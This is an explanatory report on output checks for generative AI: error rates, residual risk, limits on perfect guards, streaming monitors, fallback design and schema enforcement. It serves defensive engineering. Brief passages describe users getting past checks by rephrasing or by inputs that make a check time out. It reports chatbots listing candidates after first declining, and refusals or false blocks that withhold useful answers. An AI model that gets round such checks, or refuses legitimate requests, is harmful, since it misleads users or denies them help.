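# Validating the output of generative AI: how the checks work, why they fail and how to improve them

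## What an output check does and how its errors are counted

An output check is any step that examines what a generative AI model has produced and decides whether a person or another program may use it. Software developers call these checks validators or guardrails, and researchers who train models often call them verifiers. For example, a bank's chatbot might pass each draft reply to a second model that looks for forbidden financial advice. The machine-learning conference ICLR ran an automated checker over its 2026 submissions to find references that a language model had made up, according to *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for such tools.

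Output checks follow much the same sequence everywhere. First, the model generates an output. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The check then applies a rule to the output and returns a verdict, or a score that the system compares with a threshold. Finally, the system delivers the output if it passed and otherwise uses a fallback, such as a fixed apology, a second attempt or a human reviewer. A bad output is one that breaks the rule, whether because it is harmful, false, malformed or unsafe to run.

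Generative models need output checks because training makes good outputs likely but doesn't guarantee them. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps that produce each output and can often prove from the code that, say, a date field will always hold a date. A language model's outputs depend instead on billions of numerical weights adjusted during training. The software that runs the model also usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a good answer once and a bad one the next time.

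The input is a second source of doubt. A developer's instructions, a user's question and the text of a retrieved web page all reach the model as one stream of tokens, and the model may fail to distinguish the developer's instructions from the rest. Anyone who can add text to the input therefore has some influence over the output. The US non-profit MITRE lists this failure as number 1427 in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws, and includes it in *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*.

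### The entry in the security catalogue

MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses lists missing or inadequate output checks as *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output". A product has this weakness when it calls a generative component whose outputs nobody can directly control and "does not validate or insufficiently validates the outputs" against the intended security, content or privacy policy. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers the narrower case of output that is passed to other software.

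Members of the CWE's AI working group drafted the entry in June and July 2024, and MITRE published it in CWE 4.15 on 16 July. They chose speed over completeness and planned to add to it later. MITRE discourages analysts from using the entry to label real vulnerabilities, because the root cause may turn out to be an older flaw such as command injection. A few do so anyway. GCVE's *CWE-1426*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists three records that cite the entry. The latest, from November 2025, is a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that let an attacker with authorised access bypass a security feature.

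CWE 4.20, released on 30 April 2026, placed the entry both among the four weaknesses in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* and in a group of general software weaknesses that occur in AI products. Both placements make sense, because an invented medical fact in a chatbot's reply has no close counterpart in older software, while a model-written database command that deletes a table does the same damage as a hostile user's input did twenty years ago. The catalogue has since moved to version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) dates to 28 October 2026.

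MITRE attributes the weakness to developers relying heavily on input filtering and model alignment and overestimating how well they work. Input filtering screens the prompt before the model receives it, and alignment is training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. Neither inspects the finished output. MITRE's one example is a graphical interface to ChatGPT that validated what users typed but did not clean up what the model returned, so a script in a reply could run in the user's browser.

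MITRE gives no figures for the overconfidence, but tests of input filters suggest how large it could be. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) ran four filters on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 stopped 1,085, while OpenAI's moderation model stopped 506. A developer who expected OpenAI's filter to perform like Llama Guard would have let more than half of the queries reach the generative model. This is a good reason to follow MITRE's advice to run the generative component without special privileges, so that a bad output can do little harm even if it passes every check.

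### Kinds of check and kinds of fault

Checks differ mainly in what they compare an output with. A form check compares it with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and limits it must have. Constrained decoding enforces the schema during generation by restricting the model to tokens that the schema allows. Encoding and sanitising steps neutralise characters that the receiving program, such as a browser or a command shell, would otherwise treat as instructions. A guard model is trained to classify text or images as allowed or forbidden under a policy. A groundedness check tests whether the sources that the model received support the output's statements. An answer checker extracts a final answer and compares it with a reference answer. An execution-based check runs the output, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. A judge model is a general language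 model that assesses another model's output on request, and human reviewers do the same work more slowly.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the verifiers that developers use when training language models. They concluded that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on what kind of verifier it is.

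A check can be wrong even when it works exactly as built. Financial auditors call this a deficiency in design. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls, says such a deficiency exists when a control is missing, or when it would fail to meet its objective even if it operated as designed. Kim and colleagues found an example in citation checking. They let OpenAI's GPT-5.1 look up each reference in three bibliographic databases, and the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. Each database lacks some real papers, so this approach can flag a genuine reference even when every lookup works. With the lookups, the share of fabricated references caught rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but the share of genuine references flagged also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%. Kim and colleagues propose flagging a reference when all the databases lack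 it, and sending uncertain cases to a person.

The other fault is brittleness, where a check does well on familiar cases and fails on others. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier with no answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The verifier used the same rule for both, but the stronger model's wrong answers were more convincing. Unfamiliar material can also cause the opposite error, where a check flags correct output. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, without lookups, on papers published after its training data ended, the share of genuine references it flagged rose from an already high 41.1% to 75.9%.

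Brittleness has no exact counterpart in the audit standard. The standard's second category, a deficiency in operation, covers a sound control that does not run as designed, perhaps because the person in charge lacks the competence. A brittle software check usually runs exactly as its developers wrote it, but it fails on cases that differ from the ones they tried it on. A test set made up of familiar cases will never reveal this problem.

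### Misses, false blocks and a confusing term

A check can make two kinds of error. A miss is a bad output that the check lets through, and a false block is a good output that it stops. The miss rate is the share of *bad* outputs that are missed, and the false-block rate is the share of *good* outputs that are blocked. Because the two rates have different denominators, estimating how many errors of each kind will occur also requires the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are bad before any check.

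Most papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but these have opposite meanings in research on verifiers and research on content moderation. "Positive" refers to whatever a test is meant to detect. Verifier researchers look for correct answers, so in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) a false positive is a flawed mathematical proof that the verifier accepts. Content moderators look for harm, so in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* the false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that a filter blocks.

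| What happens | Term used here | Usual term in verifier papers | Usual term in moderation papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets through | Miss | False positive | False negative |
| A good output is stopped | False block | False negative | False positive |

A paper's title does not reliably show which meaning of "false positive" the paper uses. Kim and colleagues call their citation tools verifiers, but they use "false positive" as moderators do, for a genuine reference wrongly flagged. This report therefore uses "miss" and "false block" throughout, with figures from its sources converted where necessary.

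### From error rates to residual risk

Residual risk is the harm still to be expected after the checks have done their work. For a single check it comes to a product of four numbers:

expected harm = outputs × base rate × miss rate × harm per miss

Take a service that produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 0.5% are bad. Its check catches 95% of bad outputs and blocks 1% of good ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
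|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Good outputs | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| All outputs | 14,700 | 985,300 | 1,000,000 |

The first three factors of the formula give 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 250 misses a day. If each miss costs $20 on average, the residual risk is $5,000 a day. Among the outputs that reach users, the check reduces the share that are bad from one in 200 to about one in 3,900.

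In the left-hand column, only 4,750 of the 14,700 blocked outputs are bad, or 32%. Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, so the 1% of good outputs that the check blocks outnumber the 95% of bad outputs that it catches. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies to safeguards for language models: when the event is rare, a detector with low error rates still raises mostly false alarms. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. This check gives the right verdict on 98.98% of outputs, but one that never blocked anything would be right on 99.5%.

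The table also shows why the confusion over "false positive" matters. If a vendor advertises a false positive rate of 1%, that means 9,950 good outputs blocked each day as moderators use the term, or 50 bad outputs let through as verifier researchers use it.

The same check produces a different mix of errors when the base rate changes. *PreAct-Bench* uses a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of user queries to deployed models that are malicious. At that rate, 89% of the check's blocks would be correct, but it would also miss 4,000 bad outputs a day. For fabricated references, Kim and colleagues assume a base rate of about 2%, and at that rate only about 16% of the flags from the best independent tool in their comparison were correct. At any fixed base rate, the share of blocks that are correct depends on the ratio of the catch rate to the false-block rate. For half the blocks in the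 running example to be correct, the check would have to cut its false-block rate from 1% to about 0.48% while still catching 95% of bad outputs.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* also ran the filters on 1,000 harmless clinical questions, of which Llama Guard 3 blocked 7.4% and OpenAI's model 0.2%. At the measured rates, if 0.5% of a million daily items were bad, Llama Guard 3 would miss about 70 bad items and block 74,000 good ones, while OpenAI's model would miss 2,700 and block 2,000. The stricter filter thus avoids one miss for roughly every 27 extra false blocks, so it is the better choice only if a miss does more than about 27 times the harm of a false block. This projection is rough because the filters were screening queries, not outputs, and the 0.2% rests on two blocked questions. An operator whose filter returns a score can also trade one error for the other by moving the threshold.

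The last factor in the formula, harm per miss, is the easiest to get wrong. It is the average harm of the bad outputs that the check misses, but people tend to use the average over all bad outputs. Suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 bad outputs are mild, with a harm of 1 each, and 500 are severe, with a harm of 100 each. If the check misses 45 of the mild ones and 205 of the severe ones, there are still 250 misses, and the expected harm is 20,545. Using the average over all bad outputs would give only 2,725. The other factors can change too. A hostile user who gets blocked can rephrase and try again, which raises the base rate and probably the miss rate.

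Risk managers in other fields reason in the same terms, and European law has adopted them. In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, *Article 3* defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, both for each hazard and for the system overall. Judging each hazard separately helps guard against the averaging error described above. Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, though the article sets no figure for what is acceptable. These duties do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

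## Choosing the rule, the place of the check and the response to a failure

The error rates in the running example assume that three decisions have already been made: what counts as a bad output, where in the system the check runs, and what happens when the check blocks an output or breaks down. A better detector cannot make up for a mistake in any of these.

### From a policy in words to a testable rule

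Suppose a bank's policy is that its chatbot must not give financial advice. No program can apply that sentence directly, and two employees would probably apply it differently. A testable version might be that a reply breaks the policy if it recommends that the customer buy, sell or keep a particular product. The check must receive the customer's question as well as the reply, because "Yes, I would" is advice only if the customer asked whether to buy something. Having two people separately label the same few hundred replies is one way to find borderline cases, such as a reply that quotes a published rating of a fund. Where they disagree for reasons other than carelessness, the rule needs another clause.

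Developers often replace the rule with a proxy, something easier to compute that usually gives the same result. The simplest proxy is a list of banned words. If "buy" is on the list, the check blocks "We can't tell you whether to buy shares" and lets through "Your savings would do better in our growth fund". Another common proxy is similarity to a known bad example. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The check then blocks any reply whose embedding is close to that of a bad example. But "You should move your pension into this fund", which is advice, probably has an embedding close to that of "We can't say whether you should move your pension into this fund", which isn't.

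Trained guard models can make the same mistake. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tested several on harmless responses that share many words with unsafe requests. The models blocked between 4.5% and 11.6% of these responses, and the smallest model did worst.

A case from autumn 2026 shows that a rule against chatbots recommending election candidates can be unclear about what counts as a recommendation. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the report, NPR asked five chatbots about races in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts four produced lists of candidates that fitted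 the voter's stated preferences. Telling the chatbot that the user was in a hurry was usually enough. Anthropic's spokesperson said that Claude's two lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. Whether Claude broke the rule therefore depends on whether matching candidates to a voter's preferences counts as recommending them.

Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that if such a rule exists, "it has to work every time". A check that blocked every reply naming a candidate would nearly meet that standard, but it would also stop people from learning where the candidates stand. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a one-week sample, about 0.51% of US conversations in the company's consumer app, Claude.ai, were about elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01%. The check would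 therefore mostly block people who had not asked for a recommendation.

### When a perfect check can exist

Whether a check can work every time without such side effects is partly a mathematical question. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) treats a policy as a set of forbidden strings of text, and a guard as a program that receives a prompt and the finished output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is perfect if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every other one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether any given string is forbidden. The paper proves that a perfect guard exists for a model that can emit any finite string if and only if the policy is decidable.

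One direction of the proof is immediate, because the guard can run any algorithm that decides the policy. For the converse, suppose that a perfect guard exists, and take any string. The guard needs both a prompt and an output, and its verdict is guaranteed to be right only if the model can produce that output from that prompt. An algorithm can find such a prompt by running the model on all combinations of prompt and random seed, in a fixed order, until one produces the string. This search always ends, because the model can emit every string. The algorithm then gives the guard the prompt and the string, and the guard's verdict shows whether the policy forbids the string. This procedure decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have a perfect guard.

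Every guard for an undecidable policy gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a table of corrections would make it perfect, which is impossible. A guard that never misses a forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones. These limits also apply when the guard is a language model. Adding randomness does not remove the problem, since every randomised guard has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

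Rules about form are usually decidable. A program can find banned phrases by reading the text once, so a banned-word list can be checked perfectly, though it may be the wrong rule. Rules about meaning and effect are often not decidable. It follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no algorithm can sort all statements of arithmetic into true and false. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether running it will delete a file, either. For any program that performs no outside actions, we can write a second program that runs the first and then deletes a file. The second program deletes the file only if the first one finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will finish.

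The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may seem, because real models stop at a length limit. The limit makes the number of possible outputs finite, and for a finite set a perfect guard always exists in principle. That guard can still be hard to find. A table of all 1,000-token outputs from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 10^5000 entries, and for an undecidable policy no general method produces the guard from the length limit. Amer and colleagues avoid concluding that a particular system with a length limit lacks a usable guard.

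The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error. For any model, some finite collection of strings makes up more than, for example, 99.9% of its output. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that collection misses no forbidden output and blocks a permitted output less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can build the guard for every finite collection. The infinitely many errors may all be on strings that the model will almost never produce.

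A low average failure rate is less reassuring when some users are trying to get past the guard. If a fraction α of uses are hostile, each hostile use gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. With one hostile use in 1,000, a 20% success rate and a loss of at least $10,000 per success, the expected loss is at least $2 per use, however well the guard performs on ordinary traffic.

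Amer and colleagues therefore advise against policies of the form "the system must never output X" where X depends on meaning or effect. They recommend that policy writers state which errors they tolerate, at what rate, under what pattern of use and against which adversary, and who reviews the mistakes. This is good advice even for decidable policies, though it doesn't follow from the proof. The bank might require that its check miss at most 2% of advice in ordinary conversations and at most 10% in a test by hired attackers, with a compliance officer reviewing the misses that are discovered. Policy writers should also specify whether a rate is a share of the bad outputs or of the delivered ones. The check in the running example would break a limit of "at most 1% errors" as a share of bad outputs but meet it as a share of delivered ones.

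### Judging text and stopping actions

A policy that can't be enforced exactly before a program runs can sometimes be enforced exactly while it runs. Amer and colleagues distinguish guards, which examine a program before it runs, from monitors, which examine each action just before it happens and can stop the program. Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, writes a script, and the policy forbids deleting files. A guard would have to determine from the script's text whether it will ever delete a file, which is undecidable in general. A monitor only has to recognise a delete command when the script issues it, so it can prevent every deletion without stopping scripts that would have deleted nothing.

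This guarantee holds only if someone can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. If the script can delete files through a service that the monitor does not cover, the guarantee fails. Stopping a script halfway can also cause problems, because the effects of its earlier actions remain.

The advantage disappears when the harm lies in what a message contains. Sending an email is an ordinary action, so a monitor that must stop misleading emails has to judge their text before delivery, which is the same problem a guard has. A bank that lets an agent handle payments can enforce a limit of $500 per transfer exactly, but it can't enforce a ban on misleading explanations of those transfers without some errors. It is therefore better to apply the rule to an action when the harm can be expressed as one.

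### Every path out of the model

A check only works on the outputs that reach it. Most generative systems have several paths from the model to a user or a receiving program, and developers often add new ones after installing the check.

| Path | What receives the output | How the output can bypass the check |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | A user | A new feature, such as a voice mode, calls the model directly |
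| The developer interface (API) | Another company's software | The check belongs to the app, and the other company adds none |
| A tool call | A database, email service or other program | The check examines chat replies but not commands |
| Cached text | Later users who ask the same question | The check ran under an older rule, or never ran |

A path with no check can greatly increase residual risk. Suppose that 10% of the outputs in the running example leave by such a path and that the base rate is the same everywhere. All 500 bad outputs on that path get through, as do 225 on the checked paths, so the day's misses rise from 250 to 725. Improving the check to catch 99% of the bad outputs it receives would still leave 545 misses, while extending the existing check to the unchecked path would bring the total back to 250.

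To find paths that skip the check, a developer can start from every place in the code that calls the model and follow the output until a person or program uses it. The developer can then test each path with a harmless phrase that the check always blocks, to see whether the check runs there. Placing the check at a single gateway next to the model makes gaps less likely, but a gateway may lack context, such as whether a reply is going to a doctor or a child.

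NPR's report on chatbots and voting includes a dispute over this question. The report drew on a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder presented the results in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three voting answers from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

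Anthropic's spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers did part of the work through the developer interface. Bot Mutiny reports the non-profit's reply that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the developer interface and the website and found them comparable. If that comparison was sound, any safeguards missing from the developer interface made little difference to the answers to these questions, and voters using the website would have met a similar error rate. But a small comparison could have missed a real difference. Publishing error rates for the same prompts, sent through both interfaces on the same day, would show whether there is one.

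In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reported an earlier test in which two Claude models searched the web on 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. That result does not settle the question, because a search makes an up-to-date answer more likely but does not show that the answer is correct. The non-profit's researchers judged the facts in the answers.

Providers gave the same explanation two years earlier. Fortune (2024) quoted a Meta spokesman who called a similar test "meaningless" because it did not match what a person using a chatbot would typically see. The spokesman was not sure whether Meta's guide for developers mentioned elections. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that Anthropic's head of trust and safety said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped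 to improve the controls on the developer interface later. The objection is fair if a test claims to describe the app. But many people use these models only through other companies' products, so tests of the developer interface are more relevant to them.

Traffic on a path can also change quickly. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that elections and voting accounted for about 0.51% of US Claude.ai conversations in its autumn sample and more than 5% on Election Day. A gap in the checks on election answers that hardly mattered in the autumn sample could have affected about ten times the share of conversations when voters most needed correct answers.

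### Checking the whole response or checking as it streams

Chatbots usually display text as the model generates it, but a check of the whole response has to wait for the last token. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes ten seconds, and a system that holds it back leaves the user looking at a blank screen until then. The system can instead display the text immediately and withdraw it if it fails the check, but by then it has already shown the user the faulty text.

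A streaming check examines the partial text while the model is still writing. Running an ordinary classifier repeatedly on the partial text works badly. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses. When it judged complete responses, it missed 7.7% of the harmful ones and blocked 6.7% of the harmless ones. When it judged the text so far at every token, misses fell to 1.6%, but false blocks rose to 36.8%. False blocks probably rose partly because every extra judgment is another chance to flag a harmless response.

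Li and colleagues' own design, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual tokens. It estimates how much each new token contributes to a harmful response and stops the generation once *k* tokens have scored above a threshold. During training, a second component classifies the complete response, and the training penalises the monitor when that component predicts harm but no single token scores high. This trains the monitor to detect early signs of how a response will turn out. The seven-billion-parameter version missed 2.8% of harmful responses and blocked 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor needed the first 18% of a response to detect harm.

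Choosing *k* is much like choosing a threshold. As Li and colleagues raised it, the share of harmful responses that the monitor caught fell from about 99% to 91%, while the share of its stops that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%. They suggest a low *k* for children's services and a higher one for customer support.

These results probably overstate the monitor's performance. Li and colleagues had no reliable way to mark which words in a response were harmful, so they had a language model pick out the harmful sentences and then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. They also discarded responses where the sentence labels conflicted with the label for the whole response, which cut the collection from about 43,600 to 29,100. The test set came from the remaining responses, so it contains few of the ambiguous cases that a deployed monitor would meet.

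Kavumba and colleagues took a different approach with their monitor, StreamGuard. Earlier streaming monitors looked for the point at which a response had already become unsafe. StreamGuard instead estimates how harmful the response is likely to become:

risk of a partial response = average harm score of its likely continuations

Kavumba and colleagues produced StreamGuard's training targets by having four language models write four continuations each for a partial response. An existing guard model scored the 16 completed responses, and the average score became the target. The opening words of weapon-making instructions therefore get a high score before any instruction appears, while an opening such as "The" gets a low score even in a response that later turns harmful. In use, StreamGuard predicts the average directly from the text so far, without generating continuations. It counts a response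 as unsafe after two high scores in a row.

The eight-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of 813 unsafe responses, intervened late in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. The best-known open competitor of the same size, Qwen3Guard-Stream in its strict setting, intervened on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard wrongly blocked 4.5% of the harmless responses with suspicious wording, and Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 4.6%. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 scores instead of the average, it missed only 3.8% of unsafe responses, but its false blocks rose to 6.8%.

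"On time" here means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a user may have read most of that sentence. A system can prevent this by holding back each sentence until it is complete and the monitor has passed it. At 50 tokens a second, this delays a 25-token sentence by about half a second. The monitors add little delay, since each decision took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds, less time than an eight-billion-parameter chatbot needs to produce its next token.

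Whole-response checks are still slightly more accurate. Across six sets of responses, the best of them in Kavumba and colleagues' comparison reached an average F1 of 83.6, against 81.9 for StreamGuard. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if a detector catches most bad outputs and most of its flags are correct. Some faults also can't be detected until the response is complete, such as a missing required warning or a total that doesn't match its parts. To catch these, a system also needs a final check on the complete response, and a tool call should not run until it has passed one.

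### What happens when a check blocks or breaks

When a check finds a bad output, the system can block it, redact part of it, replace it or escalate it to a person. Blocking is simple and works for any kind of fault, but it also discards the good parts.

Redaction removes only the offending part of an output. It suits faults confined to one place, such as an account number, but it needs a check that can locate the fault, and many classifiers return only a verdict on the whole text. Redaction can also make an output worse. If a reply about a medicine includes a sentence on overdoses, and a check deletes that sentence because it mentions self-harm, the reply still gives the dosage but no longer includes the warning.

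Substitution works well when a safe answer is known in advance. For example, the system can answer a question about registering to vote with a link to the state's election office, which is more useful than an apology. The typical mistake is a substitute that fits the topic but not the question, such as a registration link for someone who asked about the history of voting rights. Escalation suits rare and serious cases, because reviewers are slow and few. Li and colleagues also mention regenerating the response or switching to another model, but both produce a new output that must be checked.

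A refusal can do harm, though designers tend to treat it as the safe outcome. Amer and colleagues point out that a withheld output could be the warning or remedy someone needed, though they present this as a possibility, not a finding. The harm can also fall more heavily on some users than on others. Gardner reports that in the voting study, 32% of answers to Spanish questions about voting were refusals, errors or blanks, against 14% for the same questions in English. The study does not show how many of these came from output checks.

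The check itself can also fail. It may crash, time out or return something that the system cannot interpret. A system fails open if it then delivers outputs unchecked, and fails closed if it withholds them. In the running example, with traffic spread evenly over the day, a one-hour failure has these effects on the day's errors:

| | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Check works all day | 250 | 9,950 |
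| Fails open for one hour | about 448 | about 9,535 |
| Fails closed for one hour | about 240 | about 50,994 |

Failing closed avoids about 208 misses but adds about 41,460 false blocks, or 199 for each miss avoided. This is the ratio of good outputs to bad ones, because a system that withholds everything stops both in the proportion in which they occur. Failing open may therefore be the better choice for ordinary chat, unless a miss does more than 199 times the harm of a false block. At a base rate of 8%, that threshold drops to 11.5 times.

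Averages are a poor guide when a user can cause the failure. If very long inputs make the check time out, a hostile user can send them to bypass the check if it fails open, or to shut down the service if it fails closed. Limits on input length and repeated requests make both attacks harder. The choice can also differ between parts of a system. The check on an agent's command to delete records or send money should fail closed, because the damage may be permanent and the command can usually wait. A chat reply might instead go through a simpler backup check, such as a list of banned phrases, until the main one recovers.

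Many systems fail open even though nobody decided that they should. For example, code that blocks an output only when the check returns "unsafe" treats an error message or an empty reply as approval. Streaming systems that display tokens without waiting for the monitor also fail open, because they keep displaying tokens when the monitor stalls. Developers can find such defaults by switching off the check in a test system and observing what reaches the user.

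## Checking that an output has the required form

When a model's output goes to another program, that program must at least be able to read it. Many such programs exchange data as JSON, a text format that represents a record as named fields with values. Developers usually write the schema for such a record in a language called JSON Schema. A system can check the output against the schema after the model finishes, or enforce the schema while the model is writing.

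### Validating a finished record

A validator first parses the output, turning its text into a record with fields. A missing bracket or a sentence before the record makes parsing fail, and the validator then cannot examine the fields. If parsing succeeds, the validator compares each field with the schema and returns a list of broken rules. If the output fails, the system often prompts the model again with the error message added.

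Suppose an online shop's chatbot writes refund records. The schema requires an order number made of the letter A and six digits, an amount between 0.01 and 500, and a currency and a reason from fixed lists. A customer who paid $49.90 for a lamp reports that it arrived broken, and the model writes:

```json
{"order_id": "A104882", "amount": 499.00, "currency": "USD", "reason": "damaged"}
```

The record passes, although the refund is ten times the order total. The schema cannot catch this because the record doesn't contain the total. Adding a field for the total would let the shop compare the two amounts, but a model that fills in both might write 499.00 twice. The shop should instead compare the refund with the total in its order database.

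| Rule for the refund record | What can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The amount is a number, not text | Schema (type) |
| The amount is between 0.01 and 500 | Schema (range) |
| The order number is A and six digits | Schema (pattern) |
| The reason is on the permitted list | Schema (list of values) |
| The amount equals the sum of the refunded items | Code that compares fields |
| The order exists and belongs to this customer | Database lookup |
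| The amount does not exceed the order total | Database lookup and comparison |
| The customer asked for a refund | Comparison with the conversation |

JSON Schema can also make a rule conditional, for example by requiring a photo when the reason is "damaged". It cannot compare two amounts or query a database.

### Enforcing the schema during generation

Constrained decoding prevents violations of form instead of detecting them. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop, which runs after some preparation:

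1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every permitted text.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and masks the rest, giving them a probability of zero.
4. The software samples one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and updates its position in the grammar.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the record is complete, and the receiving program parses it.

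Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. *XGrammar* (2024) describes a widely used decoding engine that avoids most of this work by sorting tokens in advance. At a given point in the grammar, most tokens are always allowed or always forbidden, so the engine tests only the few whose status depends on the surrounding structure. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) present its successor, *XGrammar-2*, which can also switch schemas in the middle of an output, for instance when an agent names the tool it is about to call.

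Suppose that after `"amount":` the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, which would begin a text value, 0.3 to the digit 4 and 0.1 to the digit 9. The schema requires a number, so the software removes the quotation mark and divides the other probabilities by their sum, 0.4. The digit 4 now has a probability of 0.75 and the digit 9 has 0.25. The mask guarantees that the amount will be a number, but not that it will be correct.

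Masking can even make an unlikely answer likely. Suppose a decision field allows only "refund" and "deny". The model starts with the token "re" 60% of the time and "de" 40% of the time. After "re", it would continue with "ject" 95% of the time and "fund" 5% of the time. After "de", it would always continue with "ny". Without a mask, it writes "refund" 3% of the time and "deny" 40% of the time, so "deny" makes up 93% of the valid answers. A mask allows both "re" and "de" at first, but only "fund" after "re". The system now approves the refund 60% of the time, mostly in cases where the model would have written "reject".

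*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that the cause is masking one token at a time without looking ahead. Sampling methods can approximate the right proportions, but computing them exactly is impractical. A simpler precaution is to list the permitted values in the prompt, which should make "reject" less likely.

### Where the guarantee stops

Developers should validate a model's output even when a feature enforces the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to the company's schema-enforcing feature, promises responses that always follow the supplied schema and advertises "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". But the model may refuse the request, or the output may reach its length limit before the record is complete. Decoding software may also support only part of JSON Schema.

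Geng and colleagues tested six decoding systems for over-constraint, which blocks records that the schema permits, and under-constraint, which allows records that it forbids. XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 of the 45 categories of schema features in an official test suite, while Guidance, whose developers also host the benchmark, was under-constrained in one. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of a group of difficult schemas from GitHub, but its outputs complied with essentially all of those it accepted. These results are from early 2025 and the software has changed since, but a developer can run the same kind of test on a current version.

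On large, complex schemas, enforcing the schema can lower the share of valid outputs. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, using five schemas. Of 210 outputs, 107 (51%) were valid when the schema was in the prompt, but only 77 (37%) were valid in the providers' structured-output modes. Most of the drop came from a résumé schema that yielded 26 valid outputs in prompt mode but was rejected by all three providers in structured-output mode. A 369-field schema for financial reports yielded no valid output in either mode. The models date from late 2025, so current services may accept more schemas, but developers should still test their real schema on the service they plan to use before depending on it.

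Small models can also fail because of how a developer writes the schema. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, found that some models with fewer than four billion parameters copied the schema instead of filling it in. These models' outputs broke the required form 2–3% of the time on simple schemas, but 68–69% of the time on schemas that define a structure once and refer to it elsewhere. Writing out the definition wherever the schema uses it avoids the problem.

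### Valid records with wrong values

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, one model produced valid records on all 14 tasks and the others on 11 to 13. When either of two decoding engines constrained the output, all five models produced valid records on every task. Some of the repaired records were also correct. For example, two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and forcing them to write numbers fixed the error completely.

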